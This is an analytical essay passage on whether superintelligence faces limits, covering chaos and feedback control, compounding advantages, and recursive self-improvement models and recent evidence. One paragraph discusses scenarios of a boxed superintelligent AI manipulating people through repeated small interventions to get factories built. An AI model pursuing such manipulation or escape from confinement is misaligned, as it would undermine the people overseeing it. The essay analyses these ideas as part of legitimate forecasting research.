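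Other critics doubt that a long-term plan has to predict the chaotic details at all. Wealth and technology accumulate, unlike weather, which keeps returning to the same range of states. A planner who cannot foresee the markets of the next decade can still expect money, computers and knowledge to be useful in most of them. Barak answers that simple rules capture such predictable trends best, and that people can follow simple rules. This is a good answer when people know the right rule, but they don't always find or use the best one. Tetlock's political experts, for example, did worse than statistical models.

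### How many collisions accuracy can buy

Heninger's limit of about a dozen pinball bounces comes from simple geometry. He simplifies the game to a flat, frictionless board with three round discs of radius R, separated by gaps of length L. Suppose the ball is a small distance d off course when it hits a disc. Because the disc is curved, the ball meets a surface tilted by at least d/R radians from the expected angle, and the rebound turns by twice that. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disc, the error is at least

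2 × (d/R) × L = (2L/R) × d

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, each collision multiplies the error by five, so an initial error of d grows to 5^N × d after N collisions. Once the error exceeds a disc's radius of 2 cm, a ball aimed at the disc's centre might miss the disc.

| Error at the start | Collisions until the error exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 centimetre | 1 |
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 0.1 millimetres | 4 |
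| 1 micrometre | 7 |
| 1 nanometre | 11 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 12 |

Each tenfold improvement in accuracy makes about 1.4 more collisions predictable. Heninger infers that nobody can plan to do consistently well when they cannot predict what will happen.

Gwern replies that good players do consistently well anyway. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and brings it back. The ball rarely goes among the discs, so the twelve-collision limit has almost no effect on the score. Heninger describes the same technique, but takes it as a sign that players have to avoid chaos to improve. They largely agree about how to play pinball but disagree about how much the limit on prediction matters.

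### Steering without foresight

Players can also correct the ball's course as they go. Engineers call this *feedback control*, which means measuring a system repeatedly and pushing it back whenever it strays from the target. Feedback control makes a large difference even in Guinn's own equation, which squares x and subtracts 1.9 at each step.

This equation has a balance point at about −0.966, because squaring that number and subtracting 1.9 gives −0.966 again. Without control, x would not stay there, since any small deviation nearly doubles at each step. Now suppose a controller measures x at every step to within a centimetre, calculates where the next step would take it, and adds the push needed to bring it to −0.966. If x starts at 0.5, it comes close to the balance point at step 16, when it is −0.90. The next value would have been −1.09, so the controller pushes it by 12 centimetres.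 After that, x stays within 2 centimetres of the target for as long as the controller keeps working, and no push needs to exceed 6 centimetres.

A forecaster with the same centimetre accuracy could no longer predict x at step 7, and atomic accuracy delayed the failure only until step 49. The controller can keep working indefinitely because it never has to predict more than one step ahead.

Feedback control has three requirements:

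- **Frequent observation.** If the controller measured and pushed only every fifth step, x could drift 27 centimetres in between. At every eighth step, it would lose control completely.
- **A means of acting.** Small pushes are enough only near a balance point. To hold x at zero, the controller would have to push it 1.9 metres at every step.
- **A good short-term model.** The model does not have to be perfect. A controller that subtracted 1.8 instead of 1.9 in its calculations would hold x about 10 centimetres from the target, which may be good enough.

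Gwern points out that a controller's speed, the accuracy of its model and the strength of its pushes can partly replace one another. A very fast controller can manage with a crude model and weak pushes, because errors have little time to grow. Sometimes the controller doesn't need to take measurements. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one of Guinn's chaotic systems, which rapid vibration can hold upright.

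The sensitivity that makes chaotic systems hard to predict can also allow small pushes to steer them. On Heninger's board, a nudge of 0.64 micrometres moves the ball a centimetre six collisions later. But to choose where the ball goes, the player must first know its position to within about the size of the nudge. Without that knowledge, the nudge changes the outcome just as much, but the player cannot choose the direction. Anyone who wants to reach a distant target with a single push therefore faces the same limit as a forecaster.

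AI Impacts uses this limit to dismiss stories in which a superintelligent AI confined to a box sets off a long chain of events with one remark. The remark slightly changes the listener's tone of voice in their next conversation, and the consequences multiply until someone builds the factories the AI wanted. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because chaos would disrupt it at some point. But an AI that could watch events and intervene repeatedly wouldn't need such a plan. Similarly, AI Impacts says people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but they would have to adjust what they do every day as new errors grew.

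### When adjustment replaces forecasting

Most leaders cannot control their surroundings, but they can adapt to them. The economists Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, studied how much long-range forecasts are worth to someone who can keep adjusting. In their model, a decision-maker chooses a number X in each period, such as how much a factory produces. The best choice, θ, keeps changing. The loss in each period is

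½(X − θ)² + ½α × (change in X)²

The first part is the penalty for being badly adapted, and the second is the penalty for adjusting. Because the change is squared, the penalty for a sudden shift of 10 is ten times the combined penalty for ten shifts of 1. This should favour long-range forecasts, which give time to adjust gradually.

Even so, distant forecasts matter little. When α is 3, which Millner and Heyen consider fairly large, the decision-maker follows less than 10% of the variation in θ. If she also values each period 5% less than the one before, their formula for the best policy gives her expectation for the next period 55% as much weight as her expectation for the present one. Her expectation for ten periods ahead gets about 0.2% as much.

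Millner and Heyen also asked how a decision-maker would divide a fixed amount of forecasting accuracy among different distances. She would put most of it one to four periods ahead and very little beyond ten, even with very high adjustment costs. Long-range forecasts could look more valuable than short-range ones only when Millner and Heyen ignored that later forecasts replace earlier ones. As a distant period draws near, an accurate short-range forecast can correct earlier mistakes about it.

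This result depends on being able to adjust later. *How valuable are long-run predictions?* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, gives farming as a counter-example. A farmer who has planted the wrong crop cannot change it two months later when the weather turns out badly. In the model, an error of a given size also does the same harm whatever the state of the world, and no mistake is bad enough to prevent later decisions. A government deciding whether to start a war is more like the farmer than the factory, so it would gain more from long-range forecasts if anyone could make them.

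Barak and Edelman accept that AI will be very good at short-term work. If a leader can pursue a long-term goal by making short-term forecasts and constantly correcting course, an AI would be strongest in the skills that leading requires. This weakens the case for a low ceiling on strategic ability in situations where leaders can adjust their plans.

Barak and Edelman can reply that the human chief executive has the same AI tools. The contest then depends on what the human adds, and a footnote in their own essay gives a reason to doubt that this is much. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and chess engines consistently beat engines playing alone. But no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the people no longer helped.

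In business, unlike chess, a human leader may have the trust of customers and colleagues who would not follow a machine. But a human could also slow the machine down. If a person had to approve every push in Guinn's equation, and each approval took five steps, x could drift 27 centimetres instead of 2. The person would do better to choose the target and leave the corrections to the machine. Barak and Edelman's scheme allows this as long as the machine's own goals stay short-term, so people might keep up in a fast contest by delegating most of it.

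### When a small edge decides a contest

Even if the sceptics are right that a superintelligence would be only slightly better than people at planning, its advantage could still be large, because the result of a contest depends on how the competitors compare, however close both are to the best possible planning. In an extreme case, Hutter remarks, a tiny difference could decide which of two near-perfect agents wins. Similarly, Guinn's own figure is that a chess player who finds a better move one time in twenty would win 60 to 70% of games, though *Limits of the Technological Singularity* doesn't show how he calculated it.

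A small advantage in each round becomes a large advantage over many rounds. The table gives the better player's chance of winning most of the rounds, assuming there are no draws and the rounds are independent.

| Chance of winning one round | 25 rounds | 101 rounds | 1,001 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 54% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 69% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 85% | 98% | over 99.9% |

A player with half the edge needs about four times as many rounds to be equally sure of winning. Success therefore depends on the number of independent decisions as well as on skill. A trading program can make thousands of small bets in a day, so its edge soon outweighs luck. A chief executive may make only a few decisions that determine a company's future, and luck can easily outweigh a small advantage in each.

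This may partly explain Barak and Edelman's observations that Steve Jobs succeeded at Apple but not at NeXT, another computer company he ran, and that people find it hard to judge leaders even with hindsight. If each career contains only a few decisive bets, its outcome is weak evidence of skill. A somewhat better strategist might have no visible advantage in one company but a clear one across a thousand. An AI that ran a thousand companies could have that advantage, as long as the same bad luck didn't hit them all.

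An advantage can also compound when winning one round gives the winner more to use in the next. If one firm grows 1% more than its rival every month, the ratio of their sizes rises 3.3-fold in ten years. Suppose luck also typically shifts the ratio by about 10% each month, in either direction. After ten years, luck will typically have changed it about threefold, so the better firm could still be behind. After forty years, the advantage alone multiplies the ratio by nearly 120, while luck typically changes it by a factor of about nine. The advantage eventually outweighs luck because its effect on the logarithm of the ratio grows in proportion to time, while luck's typical effect grows only with the square root of time.

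Firms rarely keep the same advantage for forty years, because their rivals learn from them or make the same discoveries independently. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) similarly argues that a small lead is usually not enough to give one AI decisive power, because competitors with similar abilities can keep developing on their own and diminishing returns may slow the leader. A lead in AI could be an exception if better systems helped their owner improve AI faster, since rivals would then have to catch up with a leader that was speeding up.

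## Whether self-improvement would stall before any ultimate limit

A developer whose AI systems speed up its own research pulls away from its rivals only while its research keeps accelerating, and the acceleration could end far below the highest possible intelligence. Human population growth slowed in a similar way. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad describes a famous model from 1960 in which the world's population grew hyperbolically and became infinite in 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion. People began to have smaller families, which the model left out, and growth slowed long before it met any physical limit.

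### Six ceilings

Ord lists six ceilings at which a self-improving AI might level off. The last column of the table adds what could raise each one.

| Ceiling | Why the rise might stop there | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even an optimal reasoner has to do experiments, loses games that are stacked against it and cannot predict some chaotic systems | Nothing |
| Resources | The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars | Expansion to other stars, which would be slow |
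| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows | A new kind of computer |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may use its computing power poorly | A new kind of algorithm |
| Training data | People have never written down much of what they know | New observations and experiments |
| The starting system | Its own weaknesses may keep it from finding the next improvement | A better starting system |

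Only the limit on intelligence itself is permanent. If intelligence stopped rising at any other limit, it could start rising again once somebody found a way past it, so a plateau would not show that the ultimate limit was near. As Ord notes, this also means that different intelligence explosions could end at different levels.

The easiest limit to overlook is a gap in the starting system's abilities. Imagine an AI that is excellent at making code run faster but cannot tell which research questions are worth asking. It would reduce the compute needed for its own training until it had removed nearly all the waste, and then it would stop improving. The resulting system would be very efficient but still unable to choose good research questions. Whether human researchers could restart progress would depend on whether they could see what was missing.

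### The time once round the loop

Growth can also run into a limit on its speed. Ord calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the *generation time*. He gives the example of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the squeal builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone.

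The steps in AI research vary widely in length. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. Improving pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, takes months. An AI can rewrite a model's wrapper, the software that gives the model tools and instructions, in seconds. But the quick steps improve only a small part of what makes a system good at research. Ord expects an AI that keeps redesigning its own wrapper without changing the model inside to run out of improvements soon.

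In a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, which Ord describes, a minimum generation time keeps computer speed from becoming infinite. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years. But suppose no doubling can take less than three months, because somebody has to build the machines. The first four doublings then take 45 months and the fifth takes three more, so computers are 32 times as fast after four years. From then on, their speed grows sixteenfold every year.

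The minimum removes the infinity but leaves growth that is extremely fast by any normal standard. Ord proves that this holds in general. If the generation time cannot fall towards zero, capability stays finite at every date, however much each round adds. He thinks it very unlikely that the generation time could get arbitrarily close to zero, and he suggests that an intelligence explosion might go through four phases, which he numbers from zero:

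- Phase 0: human researchers set the pace, and capability grows exponentially.
- Phase 1: AI takes over more of the work, each round gets shorter, and the growth rate itself climbs.
- Phase 2: the rounds cannot get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
- Phase 3: capability approaches a ceiling and the curve flattens.

This sequence assumes that each round multiplies capability by the same factor. If each round only added the same amount, capability would grow linearly in phase 2. Either way, the growth rate would stop rising at the end of phase 1, after years of increases. Observers might then conclude that the technology was reaching its limits, even though most of the growth could still be to come.

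### Recalcitrance

How long the fast phases last depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Bostrom calls this difficulty *recalcitrance*, and puts it in a simple equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. If the system does the work itself, its effort should grow with its intelligence. Suppose the two are proportional. Then if recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence, because a system would find the easy improvements first. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. Bostrom also considers recalcitrance that falls as intelligence rises. In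 his example, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and goes to infinity after eighteen.

Economists usually combine effort and difficulty in a single power:

dA/dt = kA^r

Suppose a system's capability, A, grows at a rate of kA^r. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, improvements get harder to find faster than the system gets better at finding them, so the percentage growth rate falls. If r is above 1, the opposite happens and the percentage growth rate rises. For example, let A start at 1 and k equal 1, with time in years. If r is 0.5, A is adding 10 a year by the time it reaches 100, which is growth of only 10% a year. If r is 1.5, A is adding 1,000 a year when it reaches 100, and under the equation it becomes infinite within another three months.

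| Level of A | Time to reach it, r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 years | 1.4 years | 1 year |
| 100 | 18 years | 4.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 10,000 | 198 years | 9.2 years | 1.98 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1,998 years | 13.8 years | 1.998 years |

None of these columns has an upper limit. But when r is one half, the step from 100 to 10,000 takes 180 years, so the rise would effectively have stalled for anyone alive at the time.

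### Do ideas get harder to find faster than AI labour grows?

Thorstad thinks that in almost every field, researchers make the easiest discoveries first, and each later one takes more work. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. His main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up the doubling only by spending vastly more on research. Thorstad thinks AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

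He also uses these figures against Bostrom, who had inferred from Moore's law that recalcitrance falls as systems improve. Bostrom assumed that the effort behind the doublings was roughly constant, but it rose eighteenfold over 43 years. This correction matters less if capability means the number of transistors. That number grew about 3-million-fold over the same period, so the effort needed to add one more transistor fell about 165,000-fold, even as the effort needed for one more doubling rose. As with chess ratings, whether recalcitrance rises or falls depends on the scale used to measure capability.

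In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) respond to the general worry about diminishing returns by arguing that feedback could overcome them if AI automates AI research. The chip figures show how that might happen. An eighteenfold rise over about 21 doublings means that each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the one before. Firms had to hire more human researchers to do that work, because better chips did not produce them. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, each doubling would have doubled the workforce, while the next doubling would have needed only 14% more work. Each doubling would therefore have taken 57% as long as the one before, which corresponds to an r of about 1.8.

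Ord's general rule is that r = 1 + λ − β when AI supplies all the research labour and the amount of computing hardware is fixed. Here β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research. The value of λ is 1 if researchers never duplicate one another's work, and lower if they often do. Growth is explosive whenever λ is greater than β. Thorstad gives convincing evidence that β is above zero, but his conclusion holds only if β is larger than λ.

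The calculation for chips is still far too favourable to an explosion, because it treats labour as the only thing that chip research needs. Chip makers also need factories, and AI researchers need computing power for experiments. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the last tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole process can become only ten times faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work besides the final training of its products. A million AI researchers would have to share the same chips, though they might choose their experiments much better than people do, which would partly make up for the shortage. Economists have tried to measure how well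 research labour can replace experiments in AI, but so far the results are inconclusive. Much of the disagreement about an explosion driven by software alone stems from this uncertainty.

Thorstad also objects that intelligence may grow much more slowly than hardware or software efficiency, a possibility the chip figures cannot rule out. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but nobody would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Even an explosion in hardware or software efficiency could therefore bring only a modest rise in intelligence. Ord makes the related point that many recent economic models measure how efficiently an AI uses computing power, so they describe a "labour explosion", with ever more workers of the same ability. He regards this as a lower bound, since the workers could also try to make themselves cleverer.

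### How far software could go

Even if r starts above 1, the explosion ends when software has no more room to improve. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to estimate how far away that limit is. They took the efficiency of the human brain as a reference point and interviewed people about ways software could surpass it and how big each gain might be. They then had others review the answers.

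This is a survey of informed guesses. In a discussion of the work, its co-author called the estimates of the limit "especially speculative" and agreed with a reader that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in its simulations. He also agreed that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

The width determines how many doublings are left. Software that could become a thousand times as efficient has about ten doublings left, while a trillionfold improvement would take about forty. The brain shows that a certain efficiency is possible, but it doesn't show how much better a designed system could be.

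### Whether human data keeps AI near the human level

Most of the obstacles discussed so far could stop AI progress at any level of ability. According to a popular argument, it would stop near the human level. Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, so they should seemingly end up about as good as the writers. Thorstad makes a similar argument about an AI that has absorbed the whole Library of Congress. He observes that humanity already has that knowledge, and that it has helped us only to a limited extent.

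A system that learns from people can, in principle, exceed their level. Suppose a web page prints a 30-digit number followed by its two prime factors. The writer only had to choose two primes and multiply them. To predict the page correctly, a model would have to factor the number, which is much harder. A system can also combine what many people know. If 25 people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 85% of the time. A model that learned to give the majority's answer would be more accurate than each of them. In practice, people share many of their mistakes, and a model may fail to learn the difficult predictions. So imitation can make a system better than individual humans, but it can't be relied on to make it much better.

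Benthall's argument that thinking cannot replace new data applies to any learning method. He adds that more data may not help, because a biased sample can make a perfectly rational predictor worse. He leaves open how hard it would be for an AI to collect good data, because that depends on its surroundings.

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers avoids part of this difficulty. The system attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to show the system a solution. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess this way, from the rules and games against itself. In 2022 a related system, AlphaTensor, found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers in 47 multiplications, in arithmetic that uses only zeros and ones. The best previous method, from 1969, needed 49. AlphaTensor's method could not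 have been in any human training data, and it was easy to check.

In chess and mathematics, everything there is to discover follows from the rules, so a system can produce useful new data by computation alone. Benthall's argument holds for facts that depend on the world, such as whether a drug works, but not for the consequences of rules that a system already has.

The starting system's ability still limits what it can learn from checked answers, because training can reward a correct answer only if the system sometimes finds one. If it has one chance in a thousand of solving a problem on each attempt, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If it has one chance in a million, the chance falls to 0.1%, and the system will learn almost nothing. Developers can help by starting with easier problems, as long as learning to solve those prepares the system for the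 hard ones.

The larger gap is in work whose results are hard to check. No program can score a ten-year business strategy, a new philosophical argument or a decision about which scientific question to spend two years on. Ord notes that much recent progress has relied on rewards for checkable answers, and that performance may level off where such rewards are missing. He thinks even unlimited efficiency might leave a system less capable than a human at some kinds of work.

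AI research contains both kinds of task. According to Cunningham and colleagues, checking whether a change makes a trained model run faster takes few resources, but finding out whether a new model design is better may take large training runs. They also cite the view that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Better filtering of pretraining text looks to them like a one-time gain. Exercises for reinforcement learning seem easier to multiply, and AI systems could help design them. Training data therefore looks like an obstacle that varies by field, small in mathematics and programming and much larger in work that takes years to judge, rather than a fixed barrier at the human level.

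### How strong the loop is now

AI systems already do a good deal of AI research, and most of the figures come from the companies that build them. Cunningham and colleagues collected the evidence up to September 2026:

- At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the number of lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- In Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research, its Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026. Claude models released in 2025 had managed 50%.
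- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months.

None of these shows how much faster AI itself is improving. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, and spending on AI coders shows mainly that OpenAI expects them to be worth the money. In companies' tests, models generally do better than people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complicated debugging.

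Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating without extra people or chips, which they call *self-sustaining acceleration*. They estimate that research effort has roughly tripled each year, and so has the efficiency of algorithms, meaning that training a system to a given level takes about a third of the computing power it took the year before. If effort has to triple to keep efficiency tripling, then effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

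To work out how much research effort better AI supplies, the group measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research productivity, a gain of about 15% per point.

The recent figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises research effort by only about 50%, and progress would gradually slow if nothing else grew.

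The fourfold figure is probably too high. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and speeding up the tasks they do by hand doesn't speed up the experiments they wait for. Technical workers in a survey by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. The threshold might also be higher than 15%. The surge in AI coding at OpenAI suggests that research effort has recently been growing faster than threefold. If the rate of progress hasn't risen to match, each unit of effort is producing less progress than before.

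However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the return over those eight would have been about 19% per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR (2026), two of them describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. The calibration is better evidence that the loop was too weak over roughly the past eighteen months than that it will stay too weak. Ord explains that no measurement of this kind can settle the matter, because returns can be weak over one stretch of growth and strong over a later one, or the reverse.

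Self-improvement could stall even if AI research were fully automated. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI would be able to build its own successor without help. Even if he is right, each AI might take longer than the last to build a slightly better successor. I. J. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but that would also require that improvements not get harder too quickly.

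Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to AI development, but that each added agent will bring more repetition and waste, so progress will look more linear than exponential. Whether progress looks linear will depend on the scale used to measure it, since a steady rise on Epoch's index would correspond to exponential growth in the efficiency of algorithms.

### Spurts that run out

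A burst of acceleration could also end because AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use the same amount of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45%. Making it a million times as efficient cuts the total by just under 50%. Overall progress would almost stop after the early gains, even if the one process kept improving rapidly. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They expect them where improvements are easy to check, and some of the processes have low limits of their own. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

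The systems' abilities could split in a similar way. AI might become superhuman at mathematics, programming and the kind of optimisation that improves AI, while improving much more slowly at messier work. Self-improvement would continue, because it needs only the narrow skills. Cunningham and colleagues consider this uneven progress more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. The split might not last, because a narrow system might discover, for example, a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

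More money could relieve some of the shortages. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these make AI better still. This wider loop is slower because it requires building power stations and data centres, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to intelligence. For example, at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.
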